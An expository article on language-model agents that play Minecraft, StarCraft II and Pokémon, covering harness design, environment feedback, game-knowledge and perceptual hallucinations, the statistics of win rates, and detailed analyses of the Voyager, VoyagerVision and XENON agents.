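# Language-model agents in Minecraft, StarCraft II and Pokémon: planning, stored skills, feedback, false game knowledge and scoring

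## How a language model plays a game

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, and in recent versions images, and produces more text. Since 2023, researchers have connected such models to video games through ordinary software, because the models cannot press buttons themselves. The software describes the state of the game, the model outputs a decision, and the software carries it out and describes what happened. A model that repeatedly acts and receives the results in this way is called an agent.

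Three early projects introduced techniques that later ones borrowed. In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write small programs for Minecraft and keep the ones that worked. In *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II*, Ma, Mi and colleagues (2023) built TextStarCraft II, a text version of the game that lets models command an army in words. In *POKÉLLMON*, Hu, Huang and Liu (2024) entered GPT-4 in Pokémon battles with feedback and a reference book of game facts. They chose battles because win rates are easy to measure and opponents are always available.

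### The three games

Minecraft takes place in a randomly generated world of blocks and has no fixed goal. Researchers mostly measure progress by how far the player gets through its hierarchy of tools. The player cuts wood, makes planks and sticks, and combines three planks with two sticks into a wooden pickaxe. A wooden pickaxe can break stone, and a stone pickaxe can mine iron ore. The player smelts the ore in a furnace, which needs fuel, and uses the iron to make an iron pickaxe, the weakest pickaxe that can mine diamonds. Each step depends on the one before it, so one wrong recipe can block all later progress.

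StarCraft II is a real-time war game. Each player takes one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, and sends workers to gather minerals and vespene gas to use for buildings, troops and research. Every unit also uses supply, a population limit that the player has to keep raising, up to a maximum of 200. A player who forgets to raise it accumulates resources but cannot train more units. "Fog of war" covers every part of the map where the player has no units, so the player has to scout and guess what the enemy is planning. Players call managing the economy (what to build, when to expand) macro, and moving and targeting individual units micro. The game includes a scripted opponent, the built-in AI, with ten difficulty levels. The top three give it unfair advantages such as extra vision or resources.

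Pokémon is effectively two games, a single-player adventure and a two-player battle. In the adventures, such as Pokémon Red and Blue, the player walks around a map, solves mazes and beats a series of trainers. In a battle, each player brings six creatures and has one on the field at a time. Both players choose an action at the same time, either one of the active creature's four moves or a switch to a teammate, and the side whose whole team faints loses. Every move and every creature has at least one of 18 types, such as fire, water or grass. An attack does double, normal, half or no damage depending on the move's type and the target's type, which makes 324 pairings to remember. If the target has two types, the two multipliers are multiplied together. When a player switches, the incoming creature takes whatever attack the opponent chose that turn. The opponent's reserve creatures stay partly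 hidden until they enter the battle.

### Once round the loop

Suppose the model has Charizard, a fire-type, on the field against Venusaur, a grass-type. The battle runs on Pokémon Showdown, a site for online battles between people that also accepts moves from programs. In Hu and colleagues' set-up, the turn starts when the server sends a message that reports what happened on the previous turn and asks for an action. The software updates its own record of the battle and writes it out as the text prompt for one call to the model. The prompt covers the model's own team, what the opponent has revealed so far, field conditions such as the weather, and a log of earlier turns.

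On each turn in a Pokémon battle, the model has at most nine legal choices, four moves and five switches. Suppose it replies with Fire Blast, a fire move that does double damage to the opponent's Venusaur. The software extracts the move's name from the reply, which is called parsing, and sends it to the server, which plays out both sides' choices. If the opponent anticipated Fire Blast and switched to Blastoise, a water-type, the attack hits Blastoise for half damage. The server reports the result, and the software adds a line to the next prompt saying that the move was not very effective.

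In that last step, called environment feedback, the model receives whatever the game returns after an action, as text or images. Feedback matters more for a model than for a person, because the model's parameters stay fixed during play and each call starts with only its prompt. Without the line about Fire Blast, the next call could easily produce Fire Blast again. Feedback can also include what is needed to fix a failure. In Wang and colleagues' Minecraft set-up, a failed crafting attempt returns messages such as "I cannot make stick because I need: 2 more planks".

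Over a long game, the log grows longer than a model can usefully process, so the agent has to work from notes. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, a December 2025 essay by viewers of a long-running Pokémon stream, compares the model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories and writes everything down. I think the comparison is fair for the agents of that period, and it explains why so much engineering goes into deciding what to store.

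### The harness

The harness is the software around the model in this loop. It turns the game into input, offers tools and memory, and turns the model's output into moves. Some harnesses do much more of the work than others. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that model family, describes a fairly elaborate one, which the independent developer Joel Zhang built so that Gemini 2.5 Pro could play Pokémon Blue. It reads data about the surroundings from the game's memory and gives them to the model as text, along with a screenshot. It keeps a map that fills in as the agent explores and records how often the agent has visited each tile. Every 100 turns it replaces the log of actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compresses the summaries again. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini reads the same material and criticizes the play. The main model can also call another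 instance to plan long routes.

The usual way to find out how much each part of an agent contributes is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures how far performance drops. Zhang removed the images for one stretch of the game, and the agent did roughly as well as before, evidently because nearly everything it used came as text from the game's memory. This was an informal trial of one model in spring 2025, so the result may not hold for current models. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, a personal blog post, describes a 2026 run in which Claude Fable 5 played from the screen alone. Developers had already removed some of the supports in Claude's harness by then. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* lists a critic model, hints about the visuals and general advice among those removed.

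A harness can even change the rules of the game. On one road in Pokémon Blue, a slope keeps pushing the player south, and two of its tiles are closed on every side but the north. A person can escape them by pressing buttons quickly, but Zhang's harness put a delay between presses, which trapped Gemini. The agent got out after four hours with a move that flies the player to another town. A score therefore reflects both the model and its harness, so models with different harnesses are hard to compare.

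### Buttons, commands, programs

The harness also determines what counts as an action. At the lowest level, the model chooses button presses, as Gemini did. At the next level, it chooses named commands. In TextStarCraft II, the model's reply contains orders such as "BUILD PHOTONCANNON", which the software matches against a list of actions the game allows. Ma and colleagues left only macro decisions to the model and used fixed scripts for placement and targeting. At the highest level, the model writes code. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write functions that call ready-made routines for mining or crafting, so a single reply could set off a long series of movements.

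In *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026), the model tries the game briefly, then writes a complete program that plays by itself. One part of the program reads the screen and another chooses the moves. This separation makes failures easier to diagnose, because a program that reads the screen correctly but still plays badly must have a poor strategy.

Higher-level actions require fewer calls to the model and make execution errors less likely, but they leave more of the game to code that people wrote in advance. They also make step counts hard to compare between projects, since one "step" may be a single button press in one and an entire mining trip in another.

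Comparing scores also requires checking how much time the model has to reply. A Pokémon battle is turn-based, so slow replies do little harm, and Hu and colleagues count this among its advantages as a test of reasoning. A harness can create similar conditions in a real-time game by pausing it during each call. Without pauses, the game continues while the model generates its reply. A StarCraft II match lasts around ten minutes, so a model that needs ten seconds per reply gets about sixty replies, while good players make thousands of actions.

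### Two kinds of hallucination

Models also make confident false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. One kind, the game-knowledge hallucination, is a false statement about the rules or contents of the game. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In the later remakes, he needs a special item called TEA instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro applied this fact from the remakes to Pokémon Blue and spent many hours looking for the TEA, which that game does not contain.

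A perceptual hallucination is a false reading of the current screen or state. While searching for an elevator in a hideout in Pokémon Red, Claude Opus 4.5 mistook a plain gray wall for the elevator, although it had recognized the real one earlier. The mistake did not come from false knowledge of the game. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* adds that such errors became more common when the model was close to its goal.

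The distinction also applies outside games. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, defines the perceptual kind as an internal observation that differs from the actual environment. *HalluClear* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, also separates "seeing" an element that isn't there from inventing a fact, but warns that the types often occur together.

The standard remedy for false game knowledge is retrieval, in which the harness looks up facts or past experience in an external store and adds them to the prompt. Hu and colleagues, for example, fetch descriptions of the moves and abilities on the field from a Pokédex, an encyclopedia of the game. Retrieval doesn't help a model that mistakes a wall for an elevator, and the usual fix for that is to bypass the screen. In *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025),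 the software reads the internal state of simple grid games and gives the model lines such as "Box at (2,3)".

Feedback can correct both kinds of error, but only after the model has made a mistake, and only if it reads the feedback correctly. In an example from *VideoGameBench* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash had cleared the first room of the shooter *Doom II* but went on firing because it kept describing a dead enemy as alive. Each new image should have corrected this, but the agent used up its ammunition and never left the room. Errors last longest once they get into the agent's notes or goals, because the model then treats them as true in every later call. The Gemini report calls this "context poisoning" and says that undoing it can take a very long time.

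### The older way: AlphaStar

Before language models, the strongest game programs learned by playing. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reached Grandmaster, the top league of StarCraft II, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players. Its network first learned to imitate recorded human games, which by itself put it ahead of 84% of players. It then improved through reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many games and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make winning more likely. Its opponents were other versions of the program, some of which trained only to expose the main agents' weaknesses.

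In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report 44 days of training, with 32 specialized chips for each agent. In a simplified setting, removing human data lowered the agent's Elo rating from 1,540 to 149. On this scale, a bot that never acts scores zero, and a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one.

AlphaStar controlled its units directly, choosing among roughly 10^26 possible actions at each step, at a rate of up to 22 actions every five seconds. Most language-model agents have had no training on the game they play. They start with what they learned from general training text, and anything they learn during play is kept in the prompt or in a store outside the model. A developer can therefore move the same model to a new game by writing a new harness, and the model can explain its reasons in plain words. The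 drawbacks are slow replies and false knowledge about the game, like the belief that sent Gemini looking for the TEA. AlphaStar's rank and a TextStarCraft II win rate also measure different things, because scripts handle the micro in TextStarCraft II.

### How much a win rate tells

Many published results are based on few games. If an agent's true chance of winning is *p* and it plays *n* independent games, its observed win rate varies around *p* with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 20 games at *p* = 50%, this is √(0.25/20), or about 0.11. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, which is about 22 percentage points either way. An agent that wins 10 of 20 games might have a true win rate of 30% or 70%.

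Ma and colleagues had each model play 20 games against level 5 of StarCraft II's built-in AI. GPT-3.5 Turbo won 11 and GPT-4 Turbo won 12, which is too small a difference to rank one above the other, since the uncertainty on it is about 31 percentage points. Claude 2.1 won 3, and that gap is too wide to attribute to chance.

Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many games. Reducing it to five percentage points takes nearly 400 games, or about 26 hours of play at the roughly four minutes Hu and colleagues report for a Pokémon battle with a human. Running 400 complete Pokémon adventures would be impractical. The formula also fails when an agent wins every game or none, because it then gives an error of zero. Wang and colleagues ran each of their Minecraft tests three times, and an agent with a true success rate of only 37% would still succeed in all three runs about one time in twenty.

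A win rate depends on the strength of the opponents, however many games are played. Online ladders pair players of similar strength, so almost everyone wins about half their games. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) makes this point about Pokémon Showdown, where any player not well below human level can be expected to have a raw win rate near 50%.

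## Voyager: skills stored as code in Minecraft

Voyager plays Minecraft by writing programs for its character. Wang and colleagues gave it one overall goal, to discover as many different things as possible, and let GPT-4 choose each task. Voyager saves the skills it learns as JavaScript functions, which control the character through Mineflayer, a library that turns commands such as "go to this position" into movement. It receives the game state as text, without images.

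GPT-4 proposes the next task, writes a program for it and judges whether the program succeeded, using a separate prompt for each step. GPT-3.5, which cost a fifteenth as much at the time, handles smaller jobs such as describing finished programs.

### Choosing the next task

Wang and colleagues call the part of Voyager that proposes tasks the automatic curriculum. Whenever the agent needs a task, GPT-4 receives a prompt that lists what the character carries and wears, the names of blocks and creatures within 32 blocks, the type of landscape, the time of day, and the character's health, hunger and coordinates. The prompt also lists the tasks the agent has completed and failed. GPT-4 reasons in writing about the agent's progress, then names one task in a short, fixed format such as "Craft [quantity] [item]". Because the prompt describes the surroundings, a character that starts in a desert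 should get tasks about sand and cactus before tasks about iron.

The prompt also includes background facts, which GPT-3.5 produces by writing five to ten questions about the situation, such as how to make a wooden pickaxe, and answering them. The software can fetch a Minecraft wiki page for each answer, but Wang and colleagues treat this as optional because GPT-3.5 already had good knowledge of the game. Much of Voyager's game knowledge therefore comes from the models' training text. *Lomekwi* (2026), a paper on how language models discover tools, gives the example of zombies dropping rotten flesh, which the agent never has to discover because it is already in GPT-4's knowledge.

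The prompt grows as the agent completes tasks. At first it contains only the character's position and equipment, the nearby blocks and a count of basic items such as logs and planks. The software adds nearby creatures after 5 completed tasks, the full inventory after 7, the landscape after 10, and health, hunger, time and the background facts after 15.

Wang and colleagues also forbid tasks that involve building, placing, planting or trading, because the critic reads only text and often could not tell whether the agent had done them. Voyager's scores therefore come from runs in which the agent mostly gathers, crafts and fights.

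### Writing, running and checking a program

The agent has up to four rounds to write a working program for each task. In each round, GPT-4 receives the task, the character's state, five programs from the skill library and a list of functions it may call. Wang and colleagues wrote some of these functions in advance, including `mineBlock`, `craftItem`, `smeltItem` and `exploreUntil`, which moves the character in one direction until it finds a target or time runs out. From the second round on, the prompt also contains the previous program and the feedback on it. GPT-4 explains why that program failed, plans the steps and writes a new version.

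Voyager receives environment feedback as messages that its program posts in the game's chat. It also receives execution errors from the JavaScript interpreter when a program fails, for instance because it names an item that the game does not have.

A program can also run without errors and still leave the task undone, which self-verification is meant to catch. After the program finishes, the critic receives the task and the character's current state, and returns its reasoning, a verdict of true or false and, after a failure, advice. In one example from the critic's prompt, the character has six planks, four sticks and a crafting table but no pickaxe. The verdict is false, and the advice is to craft the pickaxe from three planks and two sticks.

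When the critic approves a program, the software stores it and asks the curriculum for a new task. After four failed rounds, the software adds the task to the failed list, and the curriculum can propose it again later.

### A stone shovel, from proposal to storage

A stone shovel takes one piece of cobblestone and two sticks. Suppose the curriculum proposes it when the character has no sticks, and GPT-4 writes a program that tries to craft the shovel straight away. In Wang and colleagues' example, two messages come back through the chat. The shovel needs two more sticks, and the sticks need two more planks. GPT-4 then adds the missing steps, so that the end of the program works roughly like this:

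```
if there are fewer than 2 sticks:
    if there are fewer than 2 acacia planks:
        mine 1 acacia log
        turn it into planks
    turn planks into sticks
craft the stone shovel
```

Once the critic finds a stone shovel in the inventory, GPT-3.5 describes the program in at most six sentences. Another OpenAI model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The library stores the program with the embedding as its key.

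For each later task, GPT-3.5 drafts general advice on how to do it. Voyager combines this advice with the latest environment feedback, embeds the result, and retrieves the five programs with the closest keys. GPT-4 can call these programs or copy from them. For example, a new program that mines cobblestone can call an older one that makes a wooden pickaxe. When Wang and colleagues tested the lookup on 309 samples, the right program came first 80.2% of the time and was among the top five 96.5% of the time.

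The critic's approval shows only that a program worked once, in one situation. The shovel program above counts only acacia planks, so a character with a stack of oak planks would still go looking for an acacia tree.

Another sample program in Wang and colleagues' appendix, which turns logs into planks, has a bug. It first checks which kind of log the character has and mines one if there is none. But it never repeats the check after mining, so it then requests planks of an undefined type. The program works only if the character already has a log, which was presumably the case when the critic approved it.

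Even this limited check seems useful. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites the SkillsBench benchmark, where agents that wrote their own skills did 1.3 percentage points worse on average than agents with no skills. Only one of five configurations improved. *SoK* attributes Voyager's better results to its setting, where the software can run each program and check the outcome.

### False recipes, and what caught them

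Voyager's models made several kinds of mistakes about the game, and each kind showed up through different feedback. GPT-4 sometimes called functions that did not exist, and the interpreter reported an error. It also tried to craft an "acacia axe". Minecraft has acacia wood but no acacia axe, so `craftItem` stopped with an error, and GPT-4 changed the program to make a wooden axe.

GPT-4 also tended to use cobblestone, which does not burn in Minecraft, as furnace fuel. In this case GPT-4 gets the correction through the chat. *Minecraft gameplay and Voyager seed skills* (2026), a developer's notes on the code, lists a message for unsuitable fuel among the things `smeltItem` reports. The message helps GPT-4 fix the current program, but GPT-4 can make the same mistake in the next program that uses a furnace.

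Impossible tasks were harder to correct. The curriculum sometimes asked for a copper sword or a copper chestplate, neither of which existed in the game at the time. No rewrite of the program could succeed, so the agent could use up all four rounds before giving up. The software then added the task to a list of failed tasks, which the curriculum's prompt labels as too hard. The list doesn't separate impossible tasks from difficult ones, and GPT-4 might propose either again.

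These two examples are now out of date. Wang and colleagues tested Minecraft 1.19, according to the instructions published with their code. Mojang's official list of changes, *Minecraft Java Edition 1.21.9 The Copper Age*, shows that version 1.21.9 added a full set of copper tools, weapons and armor, which players craft from copper ingots. Beebom's *Minecraft 1.21.9 ‘The Copper Age’ Release Date Announced* (2025) gives the release date as September 30, 2025. A model with older training data could now make the opposite mistake and deny that copper swords exist. Whether a statement counts as a game-knowledge hallucination therefore depends on the game version, and a benchmark should name the version it uses.

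In *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2024) changed Minecraft's crafting recipes to contradict more of what the model remembered, then ran several agents, including Voyager, in the altered game. None of the existing agents got further than raw iron, which takes only a stone pickaxe to mine. Voyager's feedback could correct an occasional wrong recipe, but apparently not a whole set of them within the step limit.

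Wang and colleagues report that the critic also made mistakes, and sometimes did not accept spider string as proof that the agent had killed a spider. An error like this wastes rounds and can put a completed task on the failed list.

The critic can also approve a failed program, because it sees only the state after the program has run. In the examples in its prompt, rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that the agent killed a zombie, and a full hunger bar counts as proof that it ate. An agent that already had rotten flesh, or was never hungry, would pass these tests without doing anything. Approving a failed program does more lasting harm than rejecting a good one, because the failed program enters the library and later tasks may build on it.

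### What the agent achieved

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times with the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Each run lasted 160 prompting iterations, or rounds of writing code. The agent collected 63, 58 and 67 different items, an average of 63. Variants count as separate items, so oak, birch and spruce planks make three.

No language-model agent for Minecraft was available for a direct comparison, so Wang and colleagues adapted three methods designed for text tasks. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions. Reflexion adds written reflection on past failures, and here it also received Voyager's critic. AutoGPT splits a large goal into smaller ones and works through them. All three were told to explore the world and get as many items as possible. ReAct collected two to four items per run and Reflexion five. AutoGPT collected 11, 22 and 25, an average of 19. Voyager found 3.3 times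 as many as that average, which is the paper's headline figure. Voyager's lowest run found more than twice as many items as AutoGPT's highest, so three runs are enough to show that Voyager was better than these particular baselines.

Progress through the tools is the more common measure in Minecraft. The table gives the average number of iterations before the agent made its first tool of each material, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

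| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 ± 2 (3 of 3) | 11 ± 2 (3 of 3) | 21 ± 7 (3 of 3) | 102 (1 of 3) |
| Voyager without its library | 7 ± 2 (3 of 3) | 9 ± 4 (3 of 3) | 29 ± 11 (3 of 3) | never (0 of 3) |
| AutoGPT | 92 ± 72 (3 of 3) | 94 ± 72 (3 of 3) | 135 ± 103 (3 of 3) | never (0 of 3) |
| ReAct and Reflexion | never | never | never | never |

The best-known claim about Voyager, that it reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, comes from dividing AutoGPT's 92 iterations by Voyager's 6. Voyager was clearly much faster, but AutoGPT's figure varies so much between runs that the ratio is very imprecise. AutoGPT's figures also do not quite fit the 160-iteration limit. Three runs that all made an iron tool within 160 iterations could not average 135 with a spread of 103, and the item list for one AutoGPT run contains no tools. Some of the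 AutoGPT numbers probably come from longer or separate runs.

The result for diamond tools is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Voyager was the only agent to make one, a sword, and it did so in only one of three runs, after 102 iterations. The other agents also had only three runs each, so the difference could easily be luck.

Yu and Lu reran Voyager with GPT-4 Turbo in the ordinary game. Their copy reached wood, stone and iron tools after 8, 10 and 27 steps, close to the original figures. It found diamonds in two runs of three, after 113 steps on average, so Voyager could reach diamonds, though not reliably. Finding a diamond is slightly easier than making a diamond tool. Wang and colleagues also report roughly the same performance with GPT-4's June 2023 version.

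### How much the skill library helped

Voyager's skill library is its most copied idea, but the tool table shows little benefit from it. Without the library, the agent reached wood and stone tools about as quickly as with it. It took eight more iterations to reach iron tools, which is within the variation between runs. This makes sense, since a new agent has few stored programs to draw on. Wang and colleagues report that the agent without a library tended to stop finding new items later in the run, when stored programs should help most.

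The researchers tested the skill library on four tasks the agent had not attempted. They emptied the agent's inventory, placed the agent in a new world and allowed 50 iterations per attempt. Instead of using the curriculum, they had GPT-4 split each task into smaller goals.

| Task | Voyager | Voyager without its library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library | AutoGPT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3 of 3) | 36 (2 of 3) | 39 (1 of 3) | 0 of 3 |
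| Golden sword | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) | 0 of 3 |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Compass | 18 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) | 30 (2 of 3) | 0 of 3 |

Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 of 12 without it. The library cut the average from about 30 iterations to 19 but hardly changed what the agent could do. The saving was worthwhile at GPT-4's prices. In *Odyssey*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) put the cost of running Voyager with GPT-4 at thousands of dollars per experiment and used cheaper models in their own comparison.

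AutoGPT's results are the best evidence that the library is useful apart from the rest of Voyager. AutoGPT failed every attempt on its own but succeeded in 4 of 12 with Voyager's stored programs. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of agents that act in the physical world, concludes that a library can remain useful after the agent that built it is gone. But AutoGPT with the library did far worse than Voyager without it, so the rest of Voyager's design, especially its critic, probably matters more than the library.

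In the instructions for Voyager's released code, Wang and colleagues warn that GPT-4 occasionally divides a task into smaller goals illogically, and suggest that users read the list of goals and run the step again if it looks wrong. Users who follow this advice give the agent some human help.

An agent can also start with a finished library. Liu and colleagues gave theirs 183 ready-made skills on top of 40 basic ones, some of which came from Voyager, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite*. In this library, a program for mining diamonds first makes the iron pickaxe it needs. With these skills, the agent obtained a diamond within ten minutes in 92.5% of 120 attempts. The library already contains much of the planning, so this result is weak evidence about the model's abilities, though it does show how much of Minecraft's tool sequence ordinary code can handle.

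### Which parts mattered most

Wang and colleagues also ran ablations and counted the items that the agent found in each. The count fell most, by 93%, when they replaced the curriculum with tasks drawn at random from 101 items that Voyager had found in earlier runs. That leaves about four items if the full agent found its usual 63. Random tasks can require an iron helmet before the character has any wood, so the result mostly shows that order matters in Minecraft, and does not establish that GPT-4 is the best way to choose the order.

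Wang and colleagues also tried a fixed list of ten steps, from "Mine 3 wood log" to "Mine 1 diamond", and it did worse than the automatic curriculum too. But the list follows the shortest route to a diamond, and the experiment scored the variety of items. A longer list written for variety would have been a fairer comparison.

Without self-verification, the agent found 73% fewer items. With no critic to confirm success, it used all four rounds on every task, even those it had completed on the first try, so it could attempt at most 40 tasks in 160 iterations. This limit probably explains part of the drop. The critic helps both by catching failures and by letting the agent stop early, and the ablation does not separate these effects.

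Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the programs as when GPT-3.5 did. GPT-4 proposed the tasks and judged the results in both versions, so the gap comes from programming ability alone.

Among the baselines, Reflexion had the critic but no curriculum, only the broad instruction to explore. It found five items per run, and the critic has little to check when the task has no definite end. AutoGPT had neither the critic nor the library, but it split the goal into concrete steps and found about four times as many items. Together, the experiments suggest that Voyager's success depended most on choosing small tasks that the agent could complete and check, and on a model that could write working code. The library mattered less, at least within 160 iterations.

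### What the software did for the agent

Voyager's results do not measure perception or motor control, because Mineflayer handles both. It finds paths, aims, attacks and supplies the names of blocks up to 32 blocks away, including ones a player could not see. When the character dies, it returns near the same place with its inventory intact, whereas a human player normally drops everything. Wang and colleagues say they were not trying to solve perception or motor control, so they did not compare Voyager with agents that play from the screen.

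Yu and Lu asked Voyager to find a river. It succeeded in two of three attempts with the extra information it usually receives, and in none without that information. Three attempts are very few, but failure is to be expected because Voyager has no other way to perceive a river.

Text also has limits, most obviously in building. An inventory shows that the character has used some planks but not whether they now form a wall. Wang and colleagues had people either look at the structure and act as the critic or break the project into steps. With that help, Voyager built a house and a Nether portal, an obsidian frame that leads to another part of the game.

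### Adding images: VoyagerVision

Smyth and Suglia (2025), in *VoyagerVision*, tried to replace the human helpers with screenshots. They switched to GPT-4o, which accepts images, and gave all three roles a screenshot from the character's viewpoint. They also rewrote the prompts so that the curriculum encouraged building and asked the agent to carry at least 16 blocks of dirt as scaffolding. After finishing a structure, the character had to move at least four blocks away, climb a small dirt pillar and look back, to give the critic a useful picture. The curriculum prompt also stated that GPT-4o could see images.

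Smyth and Suglia tested five structures, giving the agent ten attempts at each. Half of the attempts were in an artificially flat world and half in ordinary terrain. They also checked every result by eye.

| Structure | Successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| Pole, 3 blocks high | 7 |
| Staircase | 6 |
| Wall, 4 by 4 blocks | 2 |
| Three-tier pyramid | 2 (the critic counted 4) |
| Nether portal | 1 |

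The agent succeeded in 12 of 25 attempts on flat ground and 6 of 25 in ordinary terrain, where it often failed to find a level place to build. The critic, which used images to judge the buildings, approved 20 attempts, two of them wrongly. Both mistakes were pyramids, and they made up half of the pyramids it approved. Its judgment seems to have been weakest on the more complicated shapes.

In a freer test, the agent chose its own building projects for 50 iterations. Over 12 runs, it completed an average of 2.75 different structures, and 39% of its building attempts succeeded. The original Voyager could not do this without human help, so images added a modest new ability.

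Images did not help with Voyager's original tasks. Smyth and Suglia gave the agent 30 iterations to work up to an iron pickaxe. With GPT-4o and no screenshots, it made wooden, stone and iron pickaxes after 11, 19 and 25 iterations, and with screenshots after 9, 19 and 27. Only two of three runs reached iron in each case. For gathering and crafting, the inventory already contains nearly everything the critic needs, so screenshots add little. Both versions were slower than the 6, 11 and 21 iterations that Wang and colleagues reported with the older GPT-4. Smyth and Suglia tentatively attribute this to prompts that suited the older model, but the results also come from separate experiments with three runs each.

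Smyth and Suglia attribute part of the difficulty with building to the way Voyager writes a complete program and runs it to the end before the critic checks the result. If the agent puts the second block of a wall in the wrong place, it still lays the rest, and then has to start again with a new program. They suggest taking screenshots during construction so that the agent can correct its work before the structure is finished.

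## Correcting false Minecraft knowledge from experience

Voyager's chat messages helped GPT-4 repair a program built on a wrong recipe but did not stop it from repeating the mistake later. One false recipe can block every step after it, so later projects have tried to make such corrections last.

In *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) first measured how much a small model knows about the game. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has public weights, what each of 75 items requires. It named the right ingredients for 23% of the items, but both the right ingredients and the right quantities for only 8%. About 8% of the items did not exist, because the model had invented them as ingredients for something else.

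The model also failed to correct itself. Players craft iron nuggets from an iron ingot, but the model predicted that the recipe needed iron ore and a crafting table, and it chose to mine the nugget. Lee and colleagues showed it the failed attempt and the correct recipes for three similar items, but it predicted the same recipe. When asked why the attempt had failed, it answered that the character had no iron ore, although the inventory in its prompt listed two pieces, and then it chose mining again. The inventory also held two iron ingots, so crafting would have worked immediately.

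This was a hard test because the model was small and the feedback, unlike Voyager's messages, did not name the missing ingredient. A stronger model with better feedback might have changed its answer. Lee and colleagues instead built an agent, XENON, that keeps this knowledge outside the model in a store that ordinary code revises.

### How XENON revises its recipes

XENON stores its recipes in a dependency graph, where arrows run from each ingredient to the items that need it, labelled with the quantity needed. To plan, the software follows the arrows back from the goal and lists everything the character still lacks. For each item, the language model chooses whether to mine, craft or smelt it. A separate program, the controller, carries out the action and reports only success or failure.

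The graph starts with what the agent learns from three human-written plans, for an iron sword, a golden sword and a diamond. The model then guesses the requirements of the remaining items. If it mentions a new item, the software adds that item and prompts the model for its requirements too. The software discards any guess that would make an item depend on itself.

When the agent first obtains an item, the software compares the inventory before and after, and replaces the model's guess at the recipe with the items the game used up. A success therefore reveals the whole recipe, which is more than the "binary" feedback the paper describes. Mining uses up nothing, so the software instead records the best pickaxe the character is carrying. This can overstate the requirement. If the agent is carrying a stone pickaxe when it first mines coal, the software records a stone pickaxe, although a wooden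 one is enough.

A failure is harder to interpret, because either the recipe or the action could be wrong. XENON counts the successes and failures of each action for each item. Once an action's failures exceed its successes by two, XENON removes it from the options given to the model. If all three actions are removed, XENON treats the recipe as wrong, replaces it and clears the counts for that item.

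To replace an item's recipe, the software finds the three items with the most similar names among those the agent has already obtained, and pools their ingredients into a new requirement. Each further revision raises the quantities. After more than three revisions, the software treats the item as possibly nonexistent and revises every recipe that depends on it. It also keeps trying to obtain the item, now with eight of every resource the agent has ever used in a recipe.

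XENON would use these rules to correct its recipe for the iron nugget. Suppose the character starts with nothing and gathers the iron ore and crafting table that the model predicted. Mining, crafting and smelting each fail twice, so the software discards the recipe. The similar items in Lee and colleagues' example are the iron ingot, iron pickaxe and iron shovel, and their recipes together contain a furnace, a crafting table, coal, iron ore, sticks and iron ingots. The character gathers all of these, and this time crafting works. One ingot has disappeared from the inventory, so the software lists one iron ingot as the requirement in the graph. It also records in the action memory that crafting worked, so the agent can then make nuggets without consulting the model.

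The pooled recipe was still wrong because it included five unnecessary items. It worked because it also included the right one, which the inventory showed. The method therefore needs a controller that can gather more than the correct recipe requires.

### What the correction achieved

Lee and colleagues measured how many of 67 recipes each agent had right after 400 episodes of 30 minutes of game time each. With Mineflayer, the library Voyager used, XENON got about 90% right. With STEVE-1, a neural network that plays from the screen, it got about 60%. An agent that asked the language model to correct its own recipes got about 40% in both settings, no better than one that never changed its initial guesses.

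To see which part of XENON mattered, the XENON paper used a text version of Minecraft with a perfect controller. It also changed some rules so that an item needed a different ingredient or a different action, such as mining something that players normally craft. The table gives the share of correct recipes after 3,000 steps.

| What revises recipes | What revises actions | Normal rules | Changed ingredients | Changed actions | Both changed |
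|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XENON's code | XENON's code | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| XENON's code | The model | 93% | 93% | 12% | 12% |
| XENON's code | Nothing | 84% | 84% | 12% | 12% |
| The model | XENON's code | 57% | 30% | 57% | 29% |
| Nothing | XENON's code | 53% | 13% | 53% | 13% |
| Nothing | Nothing | 46% | 13% | 19% | 11% |

The model corrected its actions well under the normal rules, where the right answer agreed with its training. When the rules contradicted its training, it did no better than an agent that never corrected its actions. It did raise the score on changed ingredients from 13% to 30%, but it stayed far behind the code.

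This reliability makes XENON slower, because it must rule out every action before treating the recipe as possibly wrong. It learned the recipes in about 1,400 steps with three possible actions, but needed roughly 10,000 when there were 45.

An agent can also know a recipe and still fail to obtain the item. In the Minecraft environment MineRL, with STEVE-1 as its controller, XENON obtained the goal item in 54% of attempts with the recipes it had learned, and in 79% when Lee and colleagues gave it the correct ones. Optimus-2, an earlier agent that used the much larger GPT-4V and also had the correct recipes, scored 45% in its developers' own tests.

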